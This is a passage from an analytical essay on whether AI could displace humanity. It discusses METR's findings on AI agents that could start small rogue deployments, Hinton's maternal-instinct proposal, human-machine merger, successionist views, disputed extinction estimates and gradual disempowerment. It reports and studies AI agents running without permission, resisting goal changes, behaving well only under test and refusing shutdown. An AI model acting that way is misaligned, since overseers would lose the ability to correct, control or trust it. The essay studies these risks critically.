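METR's reading of the agents' motives is also provisional. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far more material than they could read, so they left most of the analysis to other AI agents. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR warns that their summaries may have been too charitable. OpenAI set the period that METR could study and had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR also didn't examine how training produced the behaviour or whether the agents it studied would have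 done something worse in other circumstances, the two questions that matter most for premise 4.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether the most capable agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but not ones that would withstand serious efforts to find and stop them. The companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without anyone outside knowing. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, because agents' abilities were improving so fast. It had much less evidence about agents' future motives than about their future abilities.

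## What happens to a species that loses first place

Premise 5 is that the species that loses first place loses its life or its future. If first place means dominance, a species that loses it also loses some control over its future almost by definition, so the claim about its future needs little evidence. Whether the species also dies out, and how its members live if it doesn't, are questions of fact. The animals now under human power have fared very differently from one another.

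### Animals under human power

The passenger pigeon was probably the most numerous bird in North America in the early nineteenth century, with a population of several billion. Hunters used the telegraph to locate nesting colonies, killed the birds there and sent the meat to cities by rail. The last known bird died in a Cincinnati zoo in 1914. Hardly anyone wanted the species gone, but each hunter gained by taking more birds, and nobody with the authority to stop them did so in time. Humans could end up in a similar position if many machines, or companies using them, each gained a little from something that harmed people. Unlike the pigeons, people could notice the harm and organise against it.

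Mountain gorillas have done better. Their population has grown from a few hundred in the 1980s to just over 1,000. They live in two patches of forest in Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, about 800 km² in all. Rangers guard them, vets treat their injuries, and tourists in Rwanda pay $1,500 to spend an hour near them. Grauer's gorillas, in eastern Congo, have lost more than half their population since the mid-1990s, as militias and miners moved into their forests and hunted them for meat. As with the rhinos, the outcome depended on what people nearby wanted and whether anyone could enforce protection. Machines would likewise need some reason to keep people alive, and a reserve would still limit the people in it, just as mountain gorillas can't spread much further because farms surround their forests.

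Chickens and cattle are numerous because people want their meat, milk and eggs. People slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, most of them at about six weeks old. There are around 1.5 billion cattle, but the aurochs, their wild ancestor, died out in 1627. Machines don't eat, and humans take many years and a lot of food to raise, so machines probably wouldn't farm them this way.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari said on the podcast *The Rest Is Politics* that "in 10 years, we could be the cows," according to Plant Based News. A cow's life depends on stock exchanges and bond prices, he explained, because its owner may go bankrupt and have it killed, but no one could explain this to the cow. He said AI systems might create a financial system too complex for any human to understand, even if they meant no harm.

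Most people already can't explain how the bond market affects their lives, but some can, and governments can regulate it. A cow that understood bonds would be no better off, because it couldn't do anything about them. Harari's comparison therefore works only if people lose the power to intervene as well as the ability to understand. Losing the ability to understand could lead to losing the power to intervene, though, since regulators would hesitate to shut down a system when nobody knew what else would stop working.

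Pet dogs generally live comfortably because people enjoy their company, but they lose control over their own bodies. Owners neuter many of them, and breeders have given pugs such flat faces that many struggle to breathe. People would be in a similar position only if machines enjoyed human company or had some other lasting attachment to people, and the machines might then prefer people with traits that suited machines.

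Honeybees are useful and hard to replace. Every February, American beekeepers truck more than half of the country's hives to California to pollinate the almond trees. Wild bees get much less attention, and the rusty patched bumblebee has disappeared from most of its former range. People are in the honeybee's position now because AI needs them to run its power stations and chip factories. How long that lasts depends on whether and when that work is automated.

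People ignore most species. Plankton, for example, mostly live and die unnoticed. They have the advantages of being small and living in places that people rarely use. One could argue that far more capable machines would take as little interest in humans, but humans would have neither advantage if the machines wanted the same land.

In each case the outcome depended mainly on what people wanted and how hard it was to get, so these cases don't support a rule that a species dies out when a stronger one appears. Population size is a poor guide to how well the animals live, since chickens outnumber mountain gorillas by many millions to one. The evidence for premise 5 is therefore strong on loss of control but mixed on loss of life.

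### Mutualism between unequal species

Critics such as Richards and his co-authors expect mutualism between people and machines. Mutualism can hold even between animals that could do each other serious harm. On the Guassa plateau in Ethiopia, wolves walk among herds of geladas, which are grass-eating monkeys, and mostly ignore young geladas that they could carry off. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues reported in 2015 that the wolves caught rodents in 67% of attempts among geladas, compared with 25% elsewhere. The grazing monkeys may flush the rodents out or distract them. How the geladas benefit is less clear, although the wolves may keep other predators away.

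A rough calculation shows why a wolf might leave the young alone. Suppose that it makes ten attempts a day, so that hunting among the geladas brings it:

10 × (0.67 − 0.25) = 4.2 extra rodents a day

If a young gelada provides as much food as 20 rodents, and the herd chases off any wolf that attacks, the wolf loses more than it gains from an attack once the herd has kept it away for five days. The researchers once saw a wolf seize a young gelada. The other monkeys made the wolf drop the infant, drove it off and stopped it from coming back.

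If wolves could catch rodents just as easily away from the gelada herd, they would gain nothing from the herd's tolerance. The young geladas would then be safe only if the adults could defend them. They often could, because a herd can have hundreds of members and the wolves hunt rodents alone. People might lose both protections at once, because machines that no longer needed human labour would probably also be hard to resist.

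The partnership between people and honeyguides, a group of African birds, shows what can happen when the stronger side stops benefiting. A honeyguide leads people to a wild bees' nest. The people smoke out the bees and take the honey, and the bird eats the leftover wax. In Mozambique, Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues found in 2016 that a traditional call raised honey hunters' chance of being shown a nest from about 17% to 54%. In many parts of Africa, people now buy sugar or keep their own bees, and the partnership has largely died out. The birds survive there because they can find wax and insects by themselves. Working horses lived on feed that their owners grew, so they had no such alternative when tractors replaced them.

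The end of mutualism does the weaker side little harm if that side can still support itself. People could do that if they kept enough land and energy, which is why ownership matters so much in the economic dispute. If machines took those too, people's position would be closer to that of the horses.

### Hinton's mothers and babies

Hinton hopes for a relationship between humans and AI that doesn't depend on humans being useful. Fortune (2025) reports that he expects any capable AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He thinks people can't keep such agents submissive, so he wants developers to give them something like a maternal instinct. A baby does nothing useful for its mother, yet its crying can make her get up in the middle of the night. Hinton told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that "a mother being controlled by her baby" is the only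 model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

A superintelligent machine might be able to rewrite its own code and remove its maternal instinct. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) ("What if the future of AI is to be like a mother"), Hinton proposes designing the machine so that it wouldn't want to. A mother may wish she could sleep through her baby's crying, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer.

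Instrumental convergence works in people's favour here, because a machine that wants people to flourish has a reason to keep that goal, just as the battery machine has a reason to keep its off switch from working. But a machine would protect a faulty version of the goal just as firmly. If training produced a machine that cared about whether people smiled, for instance, it would resist attempts to make it care about whether they were happy.

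Hinton allows for some failures. He said at Ai4 that "most of them" would want to keep the instinct, and he expects the caring machines to protect people from the others. They could do so only if they were at least as powerful as the rest. Hendrycks would point out that caring for people takes resources that a selfish rival could spend on growth. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* quotes Hinton calling the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

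Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, objects that maternal instinct doesn't simply appear at birth. Many mothers don't bond with their babies at once, and attachment often develops through caring for them. Hinton himself mentioned that mothers are also under social pressure. This is a good objection to the word "instinct", but it may make the proposal slightly more realistic, because AI systems also acquire most of their behaviour through training. A greater worry is that human care is unreliable. Parents in many societies have abandoned babies, especially in times of hunger. A neglected child's best hope is usually another adult, and humanity might have no equivalent.

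At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejected the comparison as "the wrong way to frame it," ABC 17 News reported. She said that no one should be asked to give up their dignity, and she wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

Her objection is strongest on the question of control. A baby can get its mother to feed it but has no say in where the family lives. Most babies grow up and take charge of their own lives, but under Hinton's proposal humans never would. On one of his slides, Hinton described the machines as wanting people to realise "their full but rather limited potential". His proposal would prevent the first loss in premise 5 but accept much of the second. Hinton would presumably reply that people won't have the option of staying in charge.

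Hinton has also said that he doesn't know how to build such care into a machine. In November 2025, when an interviewer asked whether work on this had begun, he answered "Not really". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026), a preprint that includes this exchange, is one of the first attempts. It reverses the roles, treating the network as a child that must first learn to care from a "mother" network.

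Balogh tests this in a small simulated world where people get thirsty and the child network has two steps to bring them water, which is sometimes poisoned. The network would get more reward by doing its own task. Balogh first proves that if a learner's goal and inputs don't depend on what happens to people, it will behave the same however the designer labels harm. Care therefore has to come from outside the learner's own reward. In the simulation, it comes from a fixed list of harms, a learned measure of how acceptable each action is, and a veto that blocks unacceptable actions when an acceptable one is available.

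The veto is important because it works however much the task is worth. Suppose the designer only cut the value of a harmful action to a tenth, and bringing water was worth 3. The network would still ignore the thirsty person if its own task was worth more than 30. A fixed penalty has the same weakness unless the task's value is limited. With the learned measure protected during further training, Balogh's networks did no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, even after the mother had gone.

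These results come from a world with 27 kinds of situation, and they don't settle Hinton's main claim. Balogh has no general proof that a network would choose to keep its care if it could remove it. The networks stay kind because they can't get past the veto, so the arrangement is more like an effective restraint than a mother's love. A machine clever enough to get around the veto might have a reason to do so.

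It would also be hard to check whether a real system cared, because it might behave well only in tests, as Ofria's digital organisms did. In Tenerife, Hinton called this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner during emissions tests.

### Merging with machines

People might avoid both extinction and subordination by merging with the machines. In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called some form of human-machine merger the most optimistic long-term prospect. His 2017 blog post *The Merge* described it as probably "our best-case scenario", because it would put both sides on one team. He thought the merger had already begun, since phones and social media feeds were shaping what people did and felt. Otherwise, he thought, humans would be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands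 over to the main system.

Altman gave electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot as two examples of a merger. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* replies that friendship with a machine doesn't sound like merging with it, which seems right, since two friends can still fall out over something they both want. Altman's public language has changed. In a more recent statement quoted by The Nation (2026), he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to help people, "not entities to replace them".

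Even a physical merger with machines would protect people only if the human part kept contributing. Chess players have tried a mild version of this. For some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a person working with a computer could outplay the computer alone, but chess programs then became so strong that a human partner now adds little or nothing. A brain connected to a machine might also end up adding little if the machine improved every year and the brain didn't. Competition would favour pairs in which the machine overruled the brain more often, and people who refused to merge would have to compete with those who had.

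In 2025, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in PNAS that humans and AI might one day form a single "evolutionary individual". They compared this with the major evolutionary transitions that biologists have studied, in which things that used to reproduce separately became parts of a larger individual that reproduces as a whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed animals and plants, and some solitary insects gave rise to colonies.

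The most relevant transition produced the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend. Around two billion years ago, a microbe called an archaeon formed a partnership with a bacterium. The archaeon's line gave rise to the cell's nucleus, which holds most of the genes and does most of the regulating. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies most of the energy. Human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes. The nucleus holds the instructions for nearly all the thousand or more proteins that a mitochondrion needs, so a mitochondrion can't live or reproduce on its own.

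In every known evolutionary transition to a larger individual, the parts lost autonomy. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Having built AI would give humans no advantage, because selection acts on how well the whole reproduces, not on which part came first. The part that coordinates information and reproduction tends to gain control, and in a partnership between humans and AI, that part might not be the humans.

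For this to happen, human-AI combinations would have to reproduce and pass on their traits together. Heavy use of AI isn't enough. A central AI system that advised everyone could influence which people had children, but the combination wouldn't have offspring of its own. Rainey describes two ways a combination could reproduce. AI systems that already reproduced by themselves might form lasting partnerships with people, as the archaeon and the bacterium did. Or each child might receive an AI system copied from those of its parents, an idea from Rainey's 2023 paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. Families whose systems helped them raise more children would then leave more descendants and more copies of their systems.

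The second route would be very slow. Even with a 5% advantage, the 94 generations in the earlier example would take 2,350 years at 25 years per generation, and AI would be unrecognizable by then.

Rainey's business example could happen much sooner. Companies compete, but they don't normally reproduce. If a company stored its routines and decisions in an AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit new staff. Companies whose systems copied well would multiply, and they would tend to hire and keep people who followed the system's instructions. Unlike mitochondria, staff could still resign, as long as there were other places to work.

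Rainey acknowledges that the proposal is speculative. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the collection that includes his paper, describes such scenarios as more speculative than its other lines of enquiry. Lineages that arise from within can also break away instead of merging. Rainey's example is a facial cancer of Tasmanian devils, which began in the cells of one animal and now spreads between animals through bites. Feral AI would be closer to that case than to a merger.

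*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) quotes Hochberg as saying that a transition isn't "necessarily threatening", since earlier ones produced more complex and stable forms of life. But people, unlike the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, have plans and wishes that a merger could frustrate. According to *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (Santa Fe Institute, 2025), he and Rainey want people to steer the process so that they keep their agency. This would be the first such transition that anyone had steered.

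### Whether replacement would be bad

The argument that machines could displace humans is usually a warning, but some people in AI would accept the outcome or even welcome it. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines as heirs who would carry on human culture, and thought people should eventually retire gracefully, as parents do. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Google co-founder Larry Page argued passionately that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Page thought it would be wrong to restrain digital minds, and called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for siding with humans.

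Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, also compares AI systems to children, and asks whether parents would want a button to switch off a child who did the wrong thing. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which reproduces parts of a *Wall Street Journal* essay, quotes him as saying there is nothing "sacred about human DNA". Most species die out eventually, he said, and if humans were holding the universe back, it would be all right for them to go. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says in the essay that few people hold such views, but that those who do have a lot of influence.

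The most serious argument for letting machines replace people is that a mind's value doesn't depend on what it is made of. If a machine could suffer, enjoy music and care about its friends, it would be hard to explain why its life mattered less than a person's just because it ran on silicon. Many philosophers would agree. This is a reason to treat such machines as equals, but equal worth wouldn't entitle them to replace people, just as it doesn't entitle one person to take another's place.

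It also assumes that the machines would have experiences. IBTimes UK reports that Hinton thinks some AI systems may already be conscious, while the researchers Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi argued in *Nature* in October 2026 that none are, and that intelligence isn't enough to show consciousness. If unconscious machines replaced humanity, they might build an impressive civilisation that nobody experiences. Since nobody knows how to settle the question, replacement would be an enormous gamble even for people who don't care whether the minds that survive are human.

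Page's appeal to cosmic evolution is weaker. Natural selection explains which variants spread, but spreading doesn't make something good. The chytrid fungus has spread widely, killing many frogs, and few people think the world is better for it. Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, made this point in an 1893 lecture, when some writers were using evolution to justify leaving the poor to fend for themselves. He argued that moral progress depends on resisting the struggle for existence, not on imitating it. The *Wall Street Journal* essay raises a similar objection, describing the successionists' view as a version of "might makes right". Altman wrote in 2015 that if fitter machines replaced humans, this would in a sense be evolution working as designed, but that as a human he felt people should fight it.

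Whether the comparison with children holds depends on how the replacement happens. Most parents hope their children will outlive them and perhaps surpass them. If people gradually chose to have fewer children and left the world to machines they loved, nobody would obviously have been wronged. But killing people who wanted to live would wrong them. If parents knew their child was going to kill the neighbours, both they and the neighbours would want a way to stop it. Only a few thousand people build the most advanced AI systems, and the rest of humanity never agreed to create such successors.

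The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people may side with humanity without proving that humans are better. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who concluded that removing us would improve the universe, and suggested that any human who agreed with them should be asked which side he was on. Critics answer that racists have defended their own loyalties in a similar way. But someone who rejects loyalty to the species can still object to replacement, because people have an interest in staying alive whatever species they belong to.

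At Tenerife, Hinton observed that people think they are cleverer than chickens and so give them no rights, and he questioned whether intelligence should decide who has more rights. If it should, people would have little to complain about when superior machines treated them the way people treat chickens. Otherwise, greater intelligence gives machines no right to replace people, and people may owe chickens more than they give them.

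Some versions of utilitarianism favour replacing humans with machines. If the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare, and machines could produce more happiness than people from the same energy, then the energy should go to the machines. Many philosophers regard this as a reason to reject the theory, since it would also justify killing people to make room for happier ones. The gain from replacing humans would also be tiny, because the Earth receives such a small share of the sun's light.

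People could still hold machines back by refusing to build them, which Page objected to. But the sun will shine for roughly another five billion years. Waiting a century to find out whether machines are conscious and whether they would let people live would take about one 50-millionth of that time.

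## Whether this is the central risk

Premise 6 is that displacement by machines is the central risk from advanced AI. Whether this is true depends on whether "central" means that displacement is the most probable danger, that it would do the most damage, or that the other dangers follow from it.

Displacement isn't the most probable danger from AI, because it is a forecast and other dangers are already occurring. Criminals use AI for fraud, and police use facial recognition to track people.

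Displacement by machines has a much better claim to be the worst danger, at least if it ended in extinction. But there are other candidates. A virus that someone designed with the help of AI might kill a large part of humanity, and a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would also be a permanent loss.

It is less clear that other dangers follow from displacement. Losing control would make most problems harder to solve, but it can't have caused today's fraud. Competition between developers may be a better candidate for a common cause, because a company that drops safety checks to keep up with a rival makes both ordinary accidents and a loss of control more likely.

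### Why permanence matters

The best argument for premise 6 is that people could not undo a loss of control. According to Fakti, Hinton told the *Guardian* that "if it takes control, there's no second chance". Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI* ("The surprising claim of one of the 'godfathers of AI'") reports that he expects AI to cause an event like Chernobyl in 2026 or 2027, such as a huge power cut or a week without a working financial system. He thinks people could recover from that kind of disaster, and that it might finally make them pay attention.

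People have mostly made dangerous technologies safer by learning from accidents. Investigators study a plane crash, and engineers change the next plane. This method fails if the first serious accident leaves nobody able to change anything. Nearly everything else people care about, from health to the climate, also depends on their ability to act, so someone concerned mainly with poverty still has a reason to care whether humans stay in control.

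The argument applies only to a complete loss of control. People could still have stopped the small rogue deployments that METR thought plausible in early 2026, so they would have had a second chance. After a complete loss of control, a second chance would depend on the machines, just as the southern white rhino's depended on humans deciding to protect it.

### The dispute over Hinton's estimate

Reports differ on which outcome Hinton's figure of 10% to 20% refers to. In an interview that Fortune quotes, it was the chance that machines will "take over". Fakti gives it as the chance that AI causes human extinction in the coming decades. Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026) describes it as the chance of societal collapse. When the BBC asked Hinton about a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone, potentially within a decade, he called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" (NDTV's *Could AI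 Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*).

These outcomes shouldn't all have the same probability. If machines had a 15% chance of taking over and would kill everyone in a third of those cases, the chance of extinction from a takeover would be 5%. Hinton hopes for machines that run the world and look after people, which would be a takeover without extinction. Journalists may have caused some of the confusion, but it matters for premise 5, which also treats takeover and extinction as the same outcome.

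Hinton calls the figure a "wild guess" and told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk sensibly, although he thought it "very foolish" to assume it was as low as 1%. To explain the purpose of the number, he says you wouldn't get on a bus if someone told you it had a 10% chance of crashing (Infobae).

Huang made his objection in September 2026 on *The Ezra Klein Show*, a *New York Times* podcast. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, adding that such predictions do harm, for example by scaring young people away from college. He also cited Hinton's earlier advice to stop training radiologists (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). AI is now used in nearly every part of radiology, yet radiologists are still in short supply, and Hinton has admitted that he put too much weight on image analysis (The Decoder, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls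 out tech leaders' "god complex"*).

Hinton's wrong forecast about radiologists' jobs doesn't refute a forecast about extinction. He was largely right about the technology but wrong about the rest of a radiologist's work. That mistake is relevant because a takeover would also require much more than technical progress, including access to power stations, factories and weapons.

Huang is open to the same criticism. He told CBS News that there is a "0% chance" that the world ends in 2030 (Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*). A probability of zero needs better evidence than a probability of 10%, and he didn't offer any research for it either. Because he was talking about 2030 and Hinton usually talks about decades, they could both be right. Hinton replied on CNN that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed, and suggested that Nvidia has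 a commercial interest in rapid AI development, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). That interest is a good reason to check Huang's arguments carefully, but not to dismiss them.

Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting craters and tracking objects in the sky. Nobody has a comparable record of superintelligent machines, so Huang is right that the 10% estimate has no such basis. But the missing record doesn't justify confidence that the risk is tiny either. Hinton can best defend his weaker claim that the chance of a takeover is very likely more than 1% and less than 99%. That range is too wide to settle policy, because a government would presumably react very differently to 2% and to 90%.

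Even an accurate figure of 10% wouldn't establish premise 6, which also depends on how large the other risks are.

### Pascal's wager and finite attention

Richards and colleagues accept that a superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, but they think this is too unlikely to be a global priority alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They compare the case for prioritizing it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so by this reasoning even the most far-fetched threat of hell would outweigh every ordinary concern.

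The comparison fits only if the argument relies on an enormous loss to make up for a tiny probability. Counting just the 8.2 billion people alive today, the expected number of deaths is:

10% × 8.2 billion = 820 million

0.0001% × 8.2 billion = 8,200

A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would therefore count for less than three days of deaths on the world's roads, while a 10% chance would outweigh almost anything, so the conclusion depends on the probability, as it should. Pascal's problem returns if someone also counts everyone who might live in the future. If there were a billion billion such people, even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would count for a billion lives, more than a 10% chance does among people alive today. Hinton's case doesn't need those future people, so the comparison with Pascal mostly restates the disagreement about how likely extinction is.

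Richards and his co-authors also argue that researchers who really believed in the danger would want to stop all AI research, or even bomb data centres. Since most researchers want neither, they conclude, most must think the danger is remote. This argument was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now. By September 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI labs had signed a letter saying that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. A person can believe the risk is serious and keep working because they think a rival would otherwise do the work with less care.

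Their point about attention is harder to answer, because it holds even if the risk is fairly large. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, and people take cues from each other about what to worry about. Richards and colleagues fear that talk of extinction will draw effort away from surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and the effects of AI on workers. Some rules could also conflict. For example, restricting the open release of AI models might help keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it could make AI companies less transparent and monopolies harder to prevent.

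Events in 2023 provide a partial test of whether concern about extinction displaces concern about present harms. Public concern about extinction rose suddenly that spring, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent researchers signed public warnings. Google searches were higher afterwards than in the months before for 11 of 14 topics related to present harms, which included algorithmic bias, copyright, and several researchers and organisations that work on such problems. Searches for autonomous weapons fell.

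Overall interest in AI was also growing, which could have hidden some displacement. In a statistical model that adjusted for this growth, using searches since January 2022, most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. The model assumes that only interest in AI drives both kinds of search, which is surely too simple.

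Funding and government policy mostly show the same pattern. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The British government's AI summit in November was an exception, because three of its four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to extinction.

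Concern about extinction doesn't seem to have crowded out concern about other harms from AI, perhaps because it made people more interested in AI generally. But the evidence is from one year, long before the alarm of 2026, and foundations may have planned their grants before the spring. It also doesn't show whether AI has taken attention from climate change or pandemics, which Richards and his co-authors also fear.

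### Losing influence without a contest

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose control of their future without any machine trying to take it. Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. A coffee company will serve customers it doesn't care about because they have money, which most of them earn by doing work that somebody needs.

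If AI did people's work better and more cheaply, people would have less influence as workers and as consumers. Strikers have no leverage when machines can do their jobs, and a boycott by people with little money costs a company little. Families and employers would also stop investing in skills that they expected machines to replace, so people would fall behind sooner. Governments could try to protect workers, but companies could use their profits from automation to influence laws and public opinion.

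People might become richer while this was happening. Suppose that people direct 95% of all spending and AI systems direct 5%, and that the people's part grows by 3% a year and the machines' part by 20%. The ratio between them starts at 19 to 1 and reaches 1 to 1 when:

(1.20 / 1.03)ⁿ = 19

n = ln 19 / ln 1.165 ≈ 19 years

By then, people would spend about 75% more than at the start but direct only half of the economy. After another 19 years, they would be three times as rich as at the start but direct only about 5% of it. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, which is worse, people can no longer afford the land and energy they need.

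This account overlaps considerably with the evolutionary arguments. Companies and governments that insist on keeping people in charge lose out to those that don't, the kind of selection Hendrycks describes, and machines may outbid people for scarce resources. But the selection acts on institutions, and every machine could remain perfectly obedient. The account therefore doesn't need premise 4 or any comparison with gorillas. People would hand over one task at a time to machines, usually for a sensible reason, whereas gorillas never handed control of their affairs to humans.

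The argument's weakest step is the claim that institutions depend so heavily on needing people. Governments that live on oil revenue need their taxpayers less, and many are autocratic. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so good institutions can apparently survive when a state depends less on its taxpayers. The Norwegian state still needs Norwegians as soldiers, nurses and police officers, however, and no country has yet stopped needing its people altogether.

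Gradual disempowerment seems more probable than a takeover by hostile machines, because it requires less of the machines. It could lead to the same outcome, but more slowly, which would give people time to react. However, Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

### What people might do with machines

The species framing puts all humans on one side and all machines on the other, which leaves out the danger that people will use machines against each other. Hinton told the BBC that AI could design viruses, carry out devastating cyberattacks and cause chaos just by talking to people. A human could order any of these, and the machine would not have to be superintelligent. Richards and colleagues point out that AI in a nuclear strike system would be more likely to cause a catastrophe if it were flawed and not very clever.

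Powerful machines could also let a few people dominate everyone else. Rulers have always needed others to carry out their orders, and those others sometimes refuse. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Obedient machines would have stormed the building, so making AI obedient would increase this danger while reducing the one in premise 4.

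Kulveit and colleagues think the debate about AI and the economy already focuses on a small group of people gaining power, and they want more attention to the possibility that power passes to the machines themselves. The first could lead to the second, since a ruler who relied on machines for everything might eventually be unable to overrule them. According to Mediafax, Hinton worries not only about machines taking over but also that humanity could fail to manage AI and end up with mass unemployment, a huge gap between rich and poor, and a society torn apart.

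### What each diagnosis recommends

People who disagree about the main danger tend to recommend different remedies, and each remedy leaves some of the other dangers in place.

| Main danger | Remedy | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that evolve without supervision | Control over the copying of AI systems | Misuse by whoever has that control |
| Machines with harmful goals | Work on machine goals | Competition that makes people unnecessary |
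| Developers who race each other | Limits on competition, outside audits | Misuse of existing systems |
| Institutions that stop needing people | Laws and ownership that preserve human influence | A sudden takeover |

The remedies can also work against each other. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI, which would give enormous power to whoever held it. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which they and Boudry both support, would carry less of this risk because nobody would need to control all AI development to enforce it.

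Work on machine goals involves a similar conflict. An obedient machine would help a dictator, while a machine that cared about everyone, as Hinton proposes, might refuse. But a machine that can refuse a dictator's order can also refuse a sensible order to shut down, and people would have to trust it to judge which orders to refuse.

Limits on competition had unusually wide support in late 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced models, independent evaluations, and coordination between companies and countries. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Huang suspects that some companies asking for a slowdown really want relief from competition and product liability laws. He has a point, because an agreement between rivals to slow down can also protect them from newcomers. He says companies shouldn't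 release unsafe products, and labs that can't contain their experiments should shut down. But he also denies that anyone is pushing the labs to release untested products, which is hard to reconcile with what their employees wrote.

Huang and the employees do agree on outside safety auditors. He says Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into checking its designs, while most AI labs put 80% into making their systems more capable. Hinton wouldn't leave the rules to the companies either, and compares self-regulation to letting tobacco companies write their own health warnings.

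The hardest question is what would keep people necessary. A law could require human judges, teachers or company directors, but workers whose jobs existed only because of that law would have little bargaining power, since a government that no longer needed them could repeal it. Giving everyone a share in land or AI companies would provide income without work, but the shares would have value only while someone enforced people's rights to them. A country that kept people in jobs that machines could do more cheaply might fall behind its rivals, so it would probably need an agreement with them first.
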